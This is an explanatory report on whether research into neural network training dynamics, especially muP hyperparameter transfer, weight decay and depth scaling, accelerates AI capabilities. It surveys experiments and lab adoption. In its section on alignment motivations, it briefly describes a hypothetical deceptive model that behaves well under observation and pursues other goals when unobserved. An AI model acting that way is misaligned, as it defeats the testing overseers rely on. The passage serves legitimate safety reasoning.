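# Does research on how neural networks train speed up AI capabilities?

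## Why might research on how networks train be dual use?

Neural networks are the programs behind modern AI systems such as chatbots and image generators. Engineers train a network rather than writing its abilities by hand. They supply a very large body of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs fit them. Training dynamics are the changes in the network's internal numbers and its error during this process. Researchers use mathematics and experiments to try to explain and predict those changes.

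Some researchers in this field hope to make AI safer by predicting what a network will learn, including things nobody wants it to learn, and steering training accordingly. But a company can use the same understanding to train a stronger model for the same money. A result that helps with both is called dual use, and a gain in general AI capability that safety research produces as a side effect is called a capabilities externality. How large that externality has been for research on training depends a good deal on how training works in practice.

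### What happens in a training run

A network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A large language model has billions of weights, also called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the model's error, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.2 means that the right token typically got a probability of about 4 percent.

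The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. To reduce the loss, the algorithm moves the weights against their slopes. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the rule for the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

θ is all the weights, t is the step number, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples. The learning rate η sets the step size.

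A toy case with one weight shows why the learning rate η matters. Let the loss be ½hθ², a bowl with curvature h. The slope is hθ, so each step multiplies θ by (1 − ηh). With h = 10 and η = 0.05, the distance to the bottom halves at every step. With η = 0.25 the factor is −1.5, so every step overshoots further than the last and the loss grows without limit. This happens whenever η exceeds 2/h, which is 0.2 here. In a real network the curvature differs between directions and changes during training, so engineers cannot simply calculate the safe rate beforehand. A tiny rate avoids overshooting but wastes compute, because the weights barely move.

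The optimizer is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. SGD uses the same learning rate for every weight. Adam, a popular alternative, averages each weight's gradient over recent steps and divides the result by the gradient's recent typical size. Its variant AdamW is a common default for large models. The learning rate, batch size, width and depth are hyperparameters, settings that engineers choose before training starts.

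Researchers measure the compute of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate of the total is six operations per weight for each training token. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, which trained Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

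### Why trial and error fails at scale

The obvious way to choose hyperparameters is a grid search, which trains the model once with every combination of settings and keeps the best. Trying seven values for each of three settings takes 343 complete runs. In large-scale pre-training, the main phase of a single run often takes weeks or months, and *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls the cost of trial and error at that scale unacceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise describes extensive tuning of so large a model as not feasible.

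Tuning optimizers can take a lot of computing even on small models. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), researchers tuned optimizers on models with as few as 124 million weights. They trained 2,900 models using about 30,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do the training), and still judged that a full grid search would take too much computing.

Developers experiment on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss with the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is compute and a, b and c are constants it fitted to runs with up to 10,000 times less compute. This approach makes knowledge about how training changes with size commercially valuable. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development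 compute in 2024, only about 10 percent of it on the final runs of released models. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest covers experiments at various scales, but also synthetic data and models that were never released, so the share that better small-scale experiments could save is unknown.

### Why alignment researchers study training

In *Science of Deep Learning*, alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn proposes studying how networks train to help with alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. (Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.) His argument starts from a weakness of testing. Suppose a model is honest, but there is strong reason to believe that one 100 times larger would be deceptive, meaning it would behave well under observation and pursue other goals when it got the chance.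 Its developers would learn little from testing the larger model's answers, because a deceptive model would pass. They would need another way to predict deception, ideally before training the model. Hobbhahn compares this with nuclear physics, where a physicist can calculate roughly what a bomb will do without exploding one.

He therefore states several of the programme's goals as predictions. One is to predict from size, data, compute and hyperparameters alone whether a network will learn a given property. Another is to predict from a network's internal circuits whether it has learned two-digit addition, before testing it. The method is to pick a phenomenon, find the conditions under which it appears, form a testable hypothesis and then try to disprove it in several ways.

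Hobbhahn excludes some questions about training from safety research. In his view, the difference between Adam and SGD is only very vaguely related to alignment, and plenty of other people already work on it. Better optimizers are also among the most direct ways to make training cheaper. His argument is a much stronger case for studying what networks learn than for studying how to make them learn faster.

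Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the training data yet compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently in new situations. Developers align models largely by choosing data, such as example conversations or human preferences between answers. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines its behaviour, but nobody understands this process well.

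To show what could go wrong, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues turn to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. In a simplified form, the theory ranks solutions by a score in which lower is better:

score ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples and λ measures the complexity of the solution. Suppose a complicated solution does what the developers intend and a simple shortcut almost does. If the shortcut's loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 10, the shortcut has the better score until n reaches about 117,000. Enough data favours the intended solution, but training may end first. The theorem covers idealized Bayesian learning, which differs from gradient descent, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which transformers, the usual design for language models, approached a simpler solution before a more complex one. In that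 case the simpler solution generalized while the complex one had memorized its data, so a preference for simplicity is not always harmful.

Much of the AI safety field remains unconvinced that a theory of how networks train will help. Machine learning got this far with almost no such theory, and perhaps alignment can succeed without one too. Or networks may be too complicated to understand well enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the first objection with the example of the steam engine, which engineers built by tinkering until accidents at higher pressures made thermodynamics necessary for safety. The example gives a reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that one will arrive in time. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) by Simon, Kunin and colleagues, describes an independent safety community that, apart from three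 or four research groups, gave up hope of such a theory long ago.

A mature theory of how networks train, if it arrives, will be hard to reserve for safety. Simon and colleagues expect it to give better performance for a fixed amount of compute and data, with less tuning, and also to supply the clear description of large models that regulation and oversight need. *SLT for AI Safety*, a post that draws on the work of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, argues that as of 2025 developers used essentially the same methods to align models as to make them more capable, and that the main difference lay in the training data. On that view, a finding about optimizers or network design is dual use almost by default, and even a finding about data may be. In a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland suggested that a deep understanding of training could eventually give precise control over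 both a system's capabilities and its values. Hobbhahn concedes that people who understand a technology better can make it more efficient or powerful, although he thinks most of this research favours alignment.

### Four routes to more capable AI

A finding about how networks train can reduce the compute needed for tuning, prevent failed runs, help models learn more from the same amount of compute, or improve how developers divide compute between model size and training data.

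Tuning takes less compute when settings found on a small model also work on a large one, either directly or after adjustment by a rule. The best-known method comes from *Tensor Programs V* (2022) and relies on maximal-update parametrization (muP), a set of rules for adjusting a network's settings to its width. A more recent example is *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026), which covers further training of an existing model. The researchers ran their search on models of 100 million and 500 million weights and used the results to calculate settings for a model of 8 billion. This took 92 percent less compute than a grid search on the large model. A developer without enough compute for the full search therefore gets better settings, although the training run itself takes as much compute as before.

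Better knowledge of training also prevents failures. The same researchers tried a version of their formula that ignored the model's earlier training. With the settings it produced, training became unstable and the loss diverged at the start. A failure that early wastes little compute, but one that comes weeks into a large run can waste all the compute used since the last usable copy of the weights was saved.

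Getting more learning from each unit of compute usually takes a better optimizer, network design or data set. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) modifies Muon, a newer optimizer that works on whole matrices of weights, whereas Adam rescales each weight separately. On a small model of the GPT-2 design, the change lowered the loss from 3.1980 to 3.1945, averaged over three runs of each version. On Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights, it lowered the loss from 2.7859 to 2.7819, with one run of each. These gains are around 0.1 percent of the loss. The comparisons also use equal amounts of data, but the compute may differ because a more elaborate optimizer may do more arithmetic at every step.

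The remaining way this research could speed up capabilities is by showing developers how to spend a fixed compute budget. A developer can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on many, and a poor split yields a higher loss for the same compute. Research on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, produced a widely used rule of about 20 tokens per weight. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) followed this rule, using about 15.5 billion tokens for a model of 774 million weights. Under the rule, a developer with four times the compute would double both the model's size and the number of tokens.

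### Could help, adopted, brought forward

Almost any good result about training could speed up AI capabilities in one of these ways. Determining whether it did, and whether that changed when more capable AI arrived, is harder and requires different evidence.

A result *could help* capabilities if a fair experiment shows an improvement that a developer would want. The altered version of Muon meets this standard, but its largest test trained a model of about 600 million weights on 12 billion tokens, which takes roughly 4×10¹⁹ FLOP. Grok 4's training run used about ten million times as much compute, and a small gain can easily shrink or vanish at that scale.

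A result counts as *adopted* when a developer has used it in an important model. The evidence is a technical report, released code or a statement by staff. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows that the company used scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from compute. Adoption does not show how much a result helped. OpenAI used the formula to predict GPT-4's loss, but the report does not establish how much worse the model would have been without it. A lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that a result was not adopted, because companies keep many of their methods secret.

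A result *brought capabilities forward* only if they would have come later without the research. Publishing a method doesn't help a laboratory that already had an equivalent one in-house. If another group would have published the same finding three months later, the original work brought capabilities forward by at most three months. A published training method could also help followers catch up while doing little for the companies in the lead. Denain and Wu reason that firms behind the frontier can learn from publications, rumours and the outputs of leading models, and so skip much of the expensive experimentation. These firms should then use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax's 23 percent fits this, but Z.ai's 12 percent is close to OpenAI's 10 percent, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

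## How can a small model set the hyperparameters of a large one?

The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* tested simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the rate that suited the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest. With muP's rules for adjusting settings to width, the best rate stayed the same, so the rate found on a narrow network could be used for a wide one.

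Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out the rules by asking how much one training step changes each part of a very wide network. Most of the argument depends on how large a sum of n numbers gets as n grows.

### Why wide layers need a lower learning rate

A hidden unit in a network of width n receives n inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds the products:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

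Suppose each input has a typical size of about 1. Under muP, z should also have a typical size of about 1 at any width, and one training step should change z by an amount that does not depend on width. If the change shrank as width increased, a very wide layer would barely move from its random starting point, and if the change grew with width, training would become unstable.

Training begins from random weights that are unrelated to the inputs, so some products are positive and others negative. They largely cancel, and the sum grows only as √n. To keep z near 1, the starting weights need a typical size of 1/√n, or a variance of 1/n. Ordinary networks already follow this rule.

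Updates add up differently. Because Adam rescales each gradient, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, and the gradient mainly determines the direction. The gradient for weight wⱼ is the error signal at the unit multiplied by xⱼ. If z should rise, the weights on positive inputs go up and the weights on negative inputs go down, and every one of these changes raises z. When the network next sees the same input, nothing cancels:

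Δz ≈ η(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ ηn

With η = 0.001, one step changes z by about 0.26 at width 256. At width 4,096 it changes z by about 4.1, which is four times the size of z. Dividing the rate by 16 for the wider network brings the change back to 0.26. The learning rate of hidden layers therefore has to fall as 1/n.

### Rules for the other layers

Some parts of a language model don't add up n terms. The embedding layer is a table with a list of n numbers for each token, and the model looks up the token's list. An update moves each number by about η, however long the list is, so the embedding layer's learning rate can stay the same as n grows. The same is true of LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's outputs and then multiplies each by its own learned factor.

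The output layer sums n terms, so its learning rate must fall as 1/n. It also needs smaller starting weights, of size 1/n (a variance of 1/n²), because as the layers below it learn, their outputs may change in directions that line up with the output weights. The sum would then grow as n rather than √n if the weights were not scaled down to offset it.

muP also corrects attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. Attention scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of d numbers, the query and the key, entry by entry and adding the products. Before training, the lists are unrelated and the score grows as √d, so transformers normally divide it by √d. Training makes the lists correlated, and the score can then grow as d, so muP divides by d instead.

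*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) puts the usual settings and muP in a common form for AdamW, in which they differ in four ways. The last two columns show the change from width 256 to 4,096, a ratio of 16.

| Setting | Standard | muP | Standard, 256 to 4,096 | muP, 256 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | constant | divide by 16 | no change |
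| Variance of starting output weights | 1/n | 1/n² | divide by 16 | divide by 256 |
| LayerNorm learning rate | 1/n | constant | divide by 16 | no change |
| Factor on attention scores | 1/√d | 1/d | divide by 4* | divide by 16* |

*This assumes that d also grows 16-fold. Many models instead keep d fixed and add attention heads, in which case this factor does not change with width.

Hidden layers have the same rules in both columns, with a variance of 1/n and a learning rate of 1/n. This match depends on how "standard" is defined, which also affects how to read the later experiments. *Tensor Programs V* uses "standard" to mean one learning rate for all layers that does not change with width. Kalra and Barkeshli use it to mean one rate for all layers that falls as 1/n. A constant rate makes the hidden layers of a wide network change too much, while a rate of 1/n makes its embeddings learn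 too slowly.

Suppose a developer tunes a model of width 256 and finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works best for every layer. At width 4,096, muP lowers the rate for the hidden and output weights to 0.00025 and leaves the embedding and LayerNorm at 0.004. The typical size of the initial hidden weights falls from 1/16 to 1/64. If the output weights also started at 1/16 in the small model, they start at 1/256 in the large one. The developer calculates these values before the large run begins.

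### The first large tests

The fairest comparison in *Tensor Programs V* used a fairly small model, a German-to-English translator with 40 million weights. The researchers compared two tuning methods using the same compute for each. For direct tuning, they tried five random combinations of settings on the full model. For transfer, they tried 64 combinations on a version a quarter as wide and used muP to copy the best one to the full model. They repeated each search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer. The difference was larger among the lower-scoring searches, with a 25th percentile of 33.62 for direct tuning and 35.27 for transfer. When they copied settings from the small model without muP, training diverged.

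The team next tested the method on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They tried 256 combinations of hyperparameters on a model with 13 million weights and used the best one to train BERT-large, which has 350 million. Each small run took about 1/220 of the compute needed to train BERT-large, because the model was smaller and trained for a tenth as many steps. The whole search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 using settings that another team had already tuned well. Settings from the same search also lowered the loss of the smaller BERT-base from 1.995 to 1.970.

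The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The small model had about 40 million weights and a width of 256. The researchers trained it 467 times, using 4 billion tokens for 350 of the runs and 16 billion for the rest, while the large model was to train on 300 billion. They reported that the search used 7 percent as much compute as pre-training the large model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If every small run had finished, the runs would have processed about 3.3 trillion tokens in total. Because the small model is 168 times smaller, that takes about as much compute as training the large one on 20 billion tokens.

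The large model reached a validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Across all the evaluations, it was comparable to the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. But the two 6.7-billion-weight runs differed in more than the transferred settings. The comparison run mistakenly used an older way of representing the positions of tokens. The muP run also kept diverging until the team switched to 32-bit numbers, while the comparison run used 16-bit numbers. The experiment shows that settings from a tiny model can train a large one well, but not how much of the improvement came from the settings.

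### Where practice departs from the derivation

Kalra and Barkeshli state three assumptions behind the derivation of muP: the number of training steps stays fixed while the width grows without limit, updates align fully with the activations (the outputs of units) they act on, and the amount of data does not grow with the model.

Large training runs badly violate the assumption about steps. Kalra and Barkeshli's own widest network was 2,048 wide and trained for 10,000 steps. *Tensor Programs V* acknowledges in a footnote that its intuition assumes a width much larger than the training time, and cites its experiments as evidence that the rules are useful anyway.

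Developers also give larger models more data. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, the number of tokens quadruples too, and so does the number of steps if the batch size stays the same. Steps then grow with the square of the width, which moves wider networks further from the conditions of the theory. muP alone doesn't correct for this. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that muP kept the best peak learning rate steady across widths, but longer runs still worked best with lower rates. The paper corrects for run length with a separate cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate.

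The derivation also omits warmup, in which the learning rate starts near zero and climbs to its peak over the first part of training. When Kalra and Barkeshli warmed up for 1 to 5 percent of training, muP networks became unstable and the results were too noisy to extrapolate. With a 10 percent warmup, the curves were smoother and the best learning rates at different widths were closer together.

### What weight decay contributes

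Full alignment is the assumption that produced the factor of n in the calculation above. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how long it holds. They divided the effect of an update into two parts:

relative change in outputs = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio measures how well an update lines up with a layer's inputs, relative to how well the existing weights do. If muP's assumptions hold, the ratio grows as the square root of the network's width, because random weights line up less well with their inputs as width grows, while updates stay aligned. From width 256 to 4,096 the ratio should quadruple, so the relative change in weights has to fall to a quarter. muP achieves this by cutting the learning rate sixteenfold, because the wider network's starting weights are four times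 smaller.

In language models with the Llama architecture, the ratio depended on width only very early in training. It soon dropped to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. After that, both needed the same relative change in weights, so muP's cut would have made the wide networks learn too slowly.

Kosson and colleagues trace the failure partly to large batches. An update combines the gradients of every token in the batch. A token's own contribution lines up with its input, but the contributions of the others interfere. If the tokens are unrelated, the interference is about √(B/n) times as strong as the token's own contribution, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the number of inputs to the layer. Their batches held 1,048,576 tokens and their layers had at most 6,144 inputs, so the interference would be at least 13 times as strong. Alignment is high early in training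 because the gradients of different tokens still resemble each other.

Weight decay corrects the problem. At each step it shrinks the weights slightly by multiplying them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Updates make the weights grow, and eventually this growth balances the decay. At that point the relative change in the weights per step is proportional to √(ηλ). If a developer divides η by 16 and keeps λ fixed, the relative change in the wide network falls to a quarter, as muP prescribes. If the developer also multiplies λ by 16, a variant called independent weight decay, ηλ stays the same and so does the relative change.

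Kosson and colleagues found that the best learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay, although muP's assumptions imply that it should not. It transferred poorly with ordinary weight decay, and training without any weight decay gave results in between. The runs used 20 billion tokens and models of up to a billion weights.

They conclude that, in long runs, the practical benefit of muP's lower learning rate in hidden layers is the extra warmup it provides. In a network 16 times wider, relative changes start 16 times smaller than they would without muP's scaling, then gradually catch up. The researchers tested this by replacing the scaling with an explicit warmup that began at one sixteenth of the normal rate and rose exponentially. The best rate again transferred well, although training was less stable at high rates and the warmup sometimes needed its own tuning. Stretching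 an ordinary linear warmup to half of training did not have the same effect.

Kosson and colleagues used a simplified muP that changes the learning rates of layers but leaves out the special treatment of output weights and attention. They still regard muP with independent weight decay as a practical method, but they disagree with the explanation of why it works.

### Sixteen combinations of four changes

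Kalra and Barkeshli studied the question by separating muP into the four differences in the table. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. They trained GPT-style models with every combination at eight widths from 128 to 2,048, trying 20 learning rates and eight strengths of weight decay. The experiments took about 160,000 GPU-hours.

To compare the combinations they needed a measure of how well a learning rate transfers. Checking whether the best rate stays constant is not enough, because anyone who knows how the rate drifts can redefine it so that the drift disappears. They instead described the final loss at every width and learning rate with one formula, in which ν is the logarithm of the learning rate:

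L(ν, n) = L∞ + A·n^(−α) + ½·C·n^γ·(ν − ν∞ − B·n^(−β))²

The first two terms give the lowest loss a network of width n can reach, which falls towards L∞ as the network widens. The remaining term is the extra loss from missing the best learning rate. Its steepness is C·n^γ, and the best rate approaches ν∞ as width grows. The researchers fitted the other constants to their results.

The formula leads to three metrics. One is the predictability error, the average squared gap between the formula and the measured losses. If this error is large, small runs are of little use for predicting a large one.

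The robustness exponent, κ = α − 2β + γ, shows whether a slightly wrong learning rate matters more or less as the width n grows. The drift in the best learning rate shrinks as n^(−β). The resulting penalty scales as the square of that drift times the steepness of the loss, n^γ, which gives n^(γ − 2β). Kalra and Barkeshli compare this penalty with the improvement still available from extra width, which shrinks as n^(−α), so the relative penalty scales as n^κ. Each doubling of width halves the relative penalty if κ = −1 and doubles it if κ = +1.

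The asymptotic loss gap is the difference between a scheme's L∞ and the best L∞ among the schemes tested. It identifies schemes whose settings transfer perfectly but produce a worse model.

The standard settings did about as well as muP on two of these measures. Their loss gap was only slightly worse, and κ was strongly negative for both (−3.5 for the standard settings and −2.6 for muP). But the predictability error was about three times larger for the standard settings, because training was often unstable near the best learning rate.

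Changing only the embedding's learning rate, from 1/n to constant, removed the instability and made the standard settings match muP on all three metrics. The reverse change made muP unstable. When the researchers slowed the embedding's learning partway through a muP run, the final loss was about 0.1 to 0.2 higher, with a larger increase the earlier they slowed it. In image classifiers, which have no embedding table, speeding up the first layer's learning had a similar effect to speeding up the embedding's.

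The other three changes contributed little or gave mixed results. Smaller starting output weights made almost no difference to the standard settings, probably because warmup already compensates for large ones. A constant LayerNorm rate made the standard settings much less stable, raising the predictability error about tenfold, while lowering that rate in muP did almost no harm. Changing the attention factor alone made transfer fragile in either direction. Adding muP's factor to the standard settings raised κ to 0.5, and removing it from muP raised κ to 0.9. Every model had d = 64, though, so this change only switched the divisor of the attention scores between 8 and 64. That fixed eightfold difference is little evidence of how attention should scale as d grows.

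*Tensor Programs V* had anticipated part of the result, warning that lowering one shared learning rate to suit the hidden layers would leave the word embeddings of a wide model almost untrained. But nobody had shown that this problem accounts for nearly all of the difference, or that embeddings that learn too slowly can destabilize the rest of the network. Kalra and Barkeshli cannot yet explain the instability. They ran each configuration once, on one data set, with models of up to about a billion weights.

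### How much does the theory explain?

Kosson and colleagues seem to credit weight decay, while Kalra and Barkeshli seem to credit the embedding, but the two studies varied different things. Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding's learning rate constant and asked whether the rate for hidden layers should fall with width. Kalra and Barkeshli let the hidden rate fall as 1/n in all 16 combinations and asked which of the remaining rules matter, so their result does not test the 1/n rule, which is the core of the derivation. Together, the studies suggest that embeddings should learn quickly at any width, and that hidden layers in wide networks need smaller steps mainly at the start of training.

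The studies conflict on weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that some stable combinations transferred well without any, and that no amount of it fixed the most unstable ones. With a fixed number of steps, stronger decay also worsened the asymptotic loss. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) likewise reports no significant benefit from weight decay, but its runs lasted only 2,000 steps. Decay takes time to balance the growth of the weights, so those runs may have been too short to show the effect that Kosson and colleagues describe.

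Other experiments suggest that the theory's scaling is only approximately right. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) studies a design that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. The best learning rate transferred when the rate for hidden layers fell as n^(−3/4), an exponent halfway between those for full alignment and no alignment. From width 256 to 4,096, this rule divides the hidden rate by 8, whereas muP divides it by 16.

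Good transfer does not guarantee a good model either. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) trained models of 10 to 500 million weights on records of user activity. With muP, the best learning rates at four sizes were within a factor of two of each other, compared with a factor of five under the default settings. Yet the default settings gave a lower loss at every size. A developer who used muP in this case would need less tuning but end up with a worse model. The asymptotic loss gap is meant to reveal this kind of failure.

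Even if every assumption held, keeping the size of updates stable across widths would not by itself prove that the best learning rate stays the same. Hayou (2025) proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that under muP the best rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows, but only for linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps that give real networks most of their power. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (October 2026) still cited this as the first formal proof.

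*Tensor Programs V* also raises the question of why, as models get wider, the best learning rate stops changing while the loss is still improving. Tuning a small model is useful only if this happens, because its best settings must also be best for a larger model that performs better. Experiments show that it often happens, but the derivation doesn't explain why.

The robustness exponent, κ, measures this, and its values are less encouraging under conditions closer to real training. When Kalra and Barkeshli gave each model 20 tokens per weight and added weight decay, κ rose to about zero for most combinations. A small error in the transferred rate then does as much harm, relative to the remaining benefit of width, in a large model as in a small one. muP works well enough that many developers use some version of it, but they cannot predict from the theory at what scale it will stop working,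 so they still have to check the transferred settings at several intermediate sizes before they commit to a large run.

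## Which labs adopted hyperparameter transfer, and what did it save?

Several open models, the largest with tens of billions of weights, were trained with some documented use of muP. There are only hints that the leading companies use it. Most of the measured savings come from models with fewer than 7 billion weights. Some are in tuning before the main run, and others are improvements in the main run.

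### Open models that document their use

Cerebras, which makes AI chips, published an early and unusually detailed record in *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023). It trained seven models with 111 million to 13 billion weights using standard settings, and used muP only for a second set of five models, the largest of which had 2.7 billion weights. For the standard set, it followed earlier published models and lowered the learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.00012 as size increased. For the muP set, it tuned a model with 40 million weights and used that model's base learning rate of 0.006 at every size, with muP's rules adjusting for width.

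On average, the muP models' loss was 0.43 percent below the curve that Dey and colleagues had fitted to the standard models. According to that curve, a standard model of 2.7 billion weights would need about 8 percent more compute to lower its loss by that much. However, runs that differ only in their random seeds vary by about 0.35 percent, and muP did worse than the standard settings at two of the five sizes, 256 million and 2.7 billion. Dey and colleagues believe they were lucky with the standard settings at 2.7 billion. They also found muP more predictable, with a scatter around the trend of 0.04 percent, compared with 0.66 percent for the standard models. muP probably does make scaling smoother, but a scatter so far below the variation between seeds must be partly luck.

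*Straight to Zero* (2025) reports growing use of muP in language models. One of its three examples is a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues, apparently the report on MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) calls muP widely adopted in pre-training, though one of the seven works it cites for this is *Tensor Programs V* itself.

The largest clear case is Falcon-H1, a family of open models from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The models range from 0.5 billion to 34 billion weights (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025, *Falcon-H1*), and the Falcon team said in its announcement that a customized muP kept training smooth across them. According to NVIDIA, the team also tuned the multipliers that muP normally calculates for each part of the network, so that each part would train at the right intensity. In notes on later training, TII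 gives muP much of the credit for letting it use nearly the same settings from the smallest model to the largest, but an early wide version still had sudden jumps in the loss, even with its learning rate scaled by muP's rule.

The Falcon-H1 models used up to 18 trillion training tokens, so training the largest took at most about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

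*K2-V2* (2025), a report on a 70-billion-weight model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a more partial adoption. The team searched for a learning rate on small models and extrapolated it in proportion to 1/width, which the report calls standard practice and traces to the muP work. But the team chose the final rate, 0.00015, by looking at similar runs such as Llama 3 70B, and used the extrapolation as a check. For the batch size, it used a fitted formula that gave 1,136 sequences, then rounded up to 1,200 to suit the hardware. muP's rule helped, but it isn't clear that the model would have turned out differently without it.

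### Hints about OpenAI and xAI

*Tensor Programs V* has ten authors, five of whom also co-wrote OpenAI's report on GPT-4: Igor Babuschkin, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi, Nick Ryder and Jakub Pachocki, who is now OpenAI's chief scientist. The GPT-4 report lists *Tensor Programs V* in its references but never cites it in the text. The reference may be left over from a passage OpenAI removed before publication.

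OpenAI helped develop hyperparameter transfer, so it had people who understood the method well, and it probably at least tried it. This doesn't show that GPT-4 used the method. If GPT-4 did, OpenAI knew the method from helping to develop it, and publication mainly helped other developers.

Babuschkin and Greg Yang, the paper's lead author, later helped found xAI. xAI's released code for its Grok model contains fixed multipliers similar to those in muP. This is weaker evidence that xAI used muP than a technical report would be, because the original transformer also multiplied its embeddings by a constant, and code for running a finished model does not show how its developers chose the learning rate.

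It is not publicly known whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI use muP, one of its extensions, a fitted formula or an unpublished method for their current frontier models.

### Extending the rules to depth

muP's rules cover width, but developers usually make larger models deeper as well. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole network. A deeper network makes more of these additions, so the same settings produce larger changes in total. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compare ways of shrinking each addition:

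h ← h + F(h) / m^α

Here h is the running list, F(h) is the block's output, and m is the network's depth divided by the depth of the small model used for tuning. The exponent α ranges from 0.5 to 1. If the small model has 2 layers and the large one has 128, then m is 64. Each block's output shrinks by a factor of 8 with α = 0.5 and by a factor of 64 with α = 1, which the researchers call CompleteP.

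An exponent of 0.5 is enough to keep the network stable at the start, because random outputs partly cancel. But it also requires a lower learning rate in deep networks, here by a factor of 8, and the researchers argue that this changes how the blocks learn. If a block multiplies its input by two weights in turn, changing both weights has a separate effect from each change and a joint effect from the product of the changes. The joint effect shrinks relative to the separate effects as m^(α−1). With α = 0.5, it is 8 times weaker in the 128-layer network than in the small model. The deep network therefore learns in a simpler way, which gives less reason to expect the same settings to suit both. With α = 1, the balance between the effects stays the same at any depth.

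In short training runs on 300 million tokens, CompleteP was the only one of four schemes whose best learning rate and starting weights stayed stable from 2 to 128 layers. The researchers then trained models with up to 1.9 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight and varied the ratio of width to depth. They fitted a curve of loss against compute and used it to convert differences in loss into differences in compute.

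With the best model shape, which had 32 layers, CompleteP lowered the loss from muP's 2.302 to 2.286, equivalent to saving 11.8 percent of the compute. With 179 layers, it lowered the loss from 2.386 to 2.330, equivalent to saving 34.4 percent. The larger saving matters little for ordinary training, because the 179-layer CompleteP model still had a higher loss than the 32-layer muP model. It matters mainly for hardware with little memory, which can load a deep, narrow model one layer at a time.

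Both figures also depend on a comparison that puts muP at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the settings on a model with 2 layers and muP doesn't guarantee that settings transfer across depths. A developer could tune muP on a narrow model with 32 layers, and would probably lose less. The curve is based on three points, but these span a 256-fold range of compute, and the researchers used the curve only within that range.

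### Batch size, run length and separate settings for each part

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) added rules for batch size and training length. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient, so each step can be larger. Under these rules, quadrupling the batch size doubles the learning rate and weight decay, while quadrupling the number of steps at the same batch size halves both.

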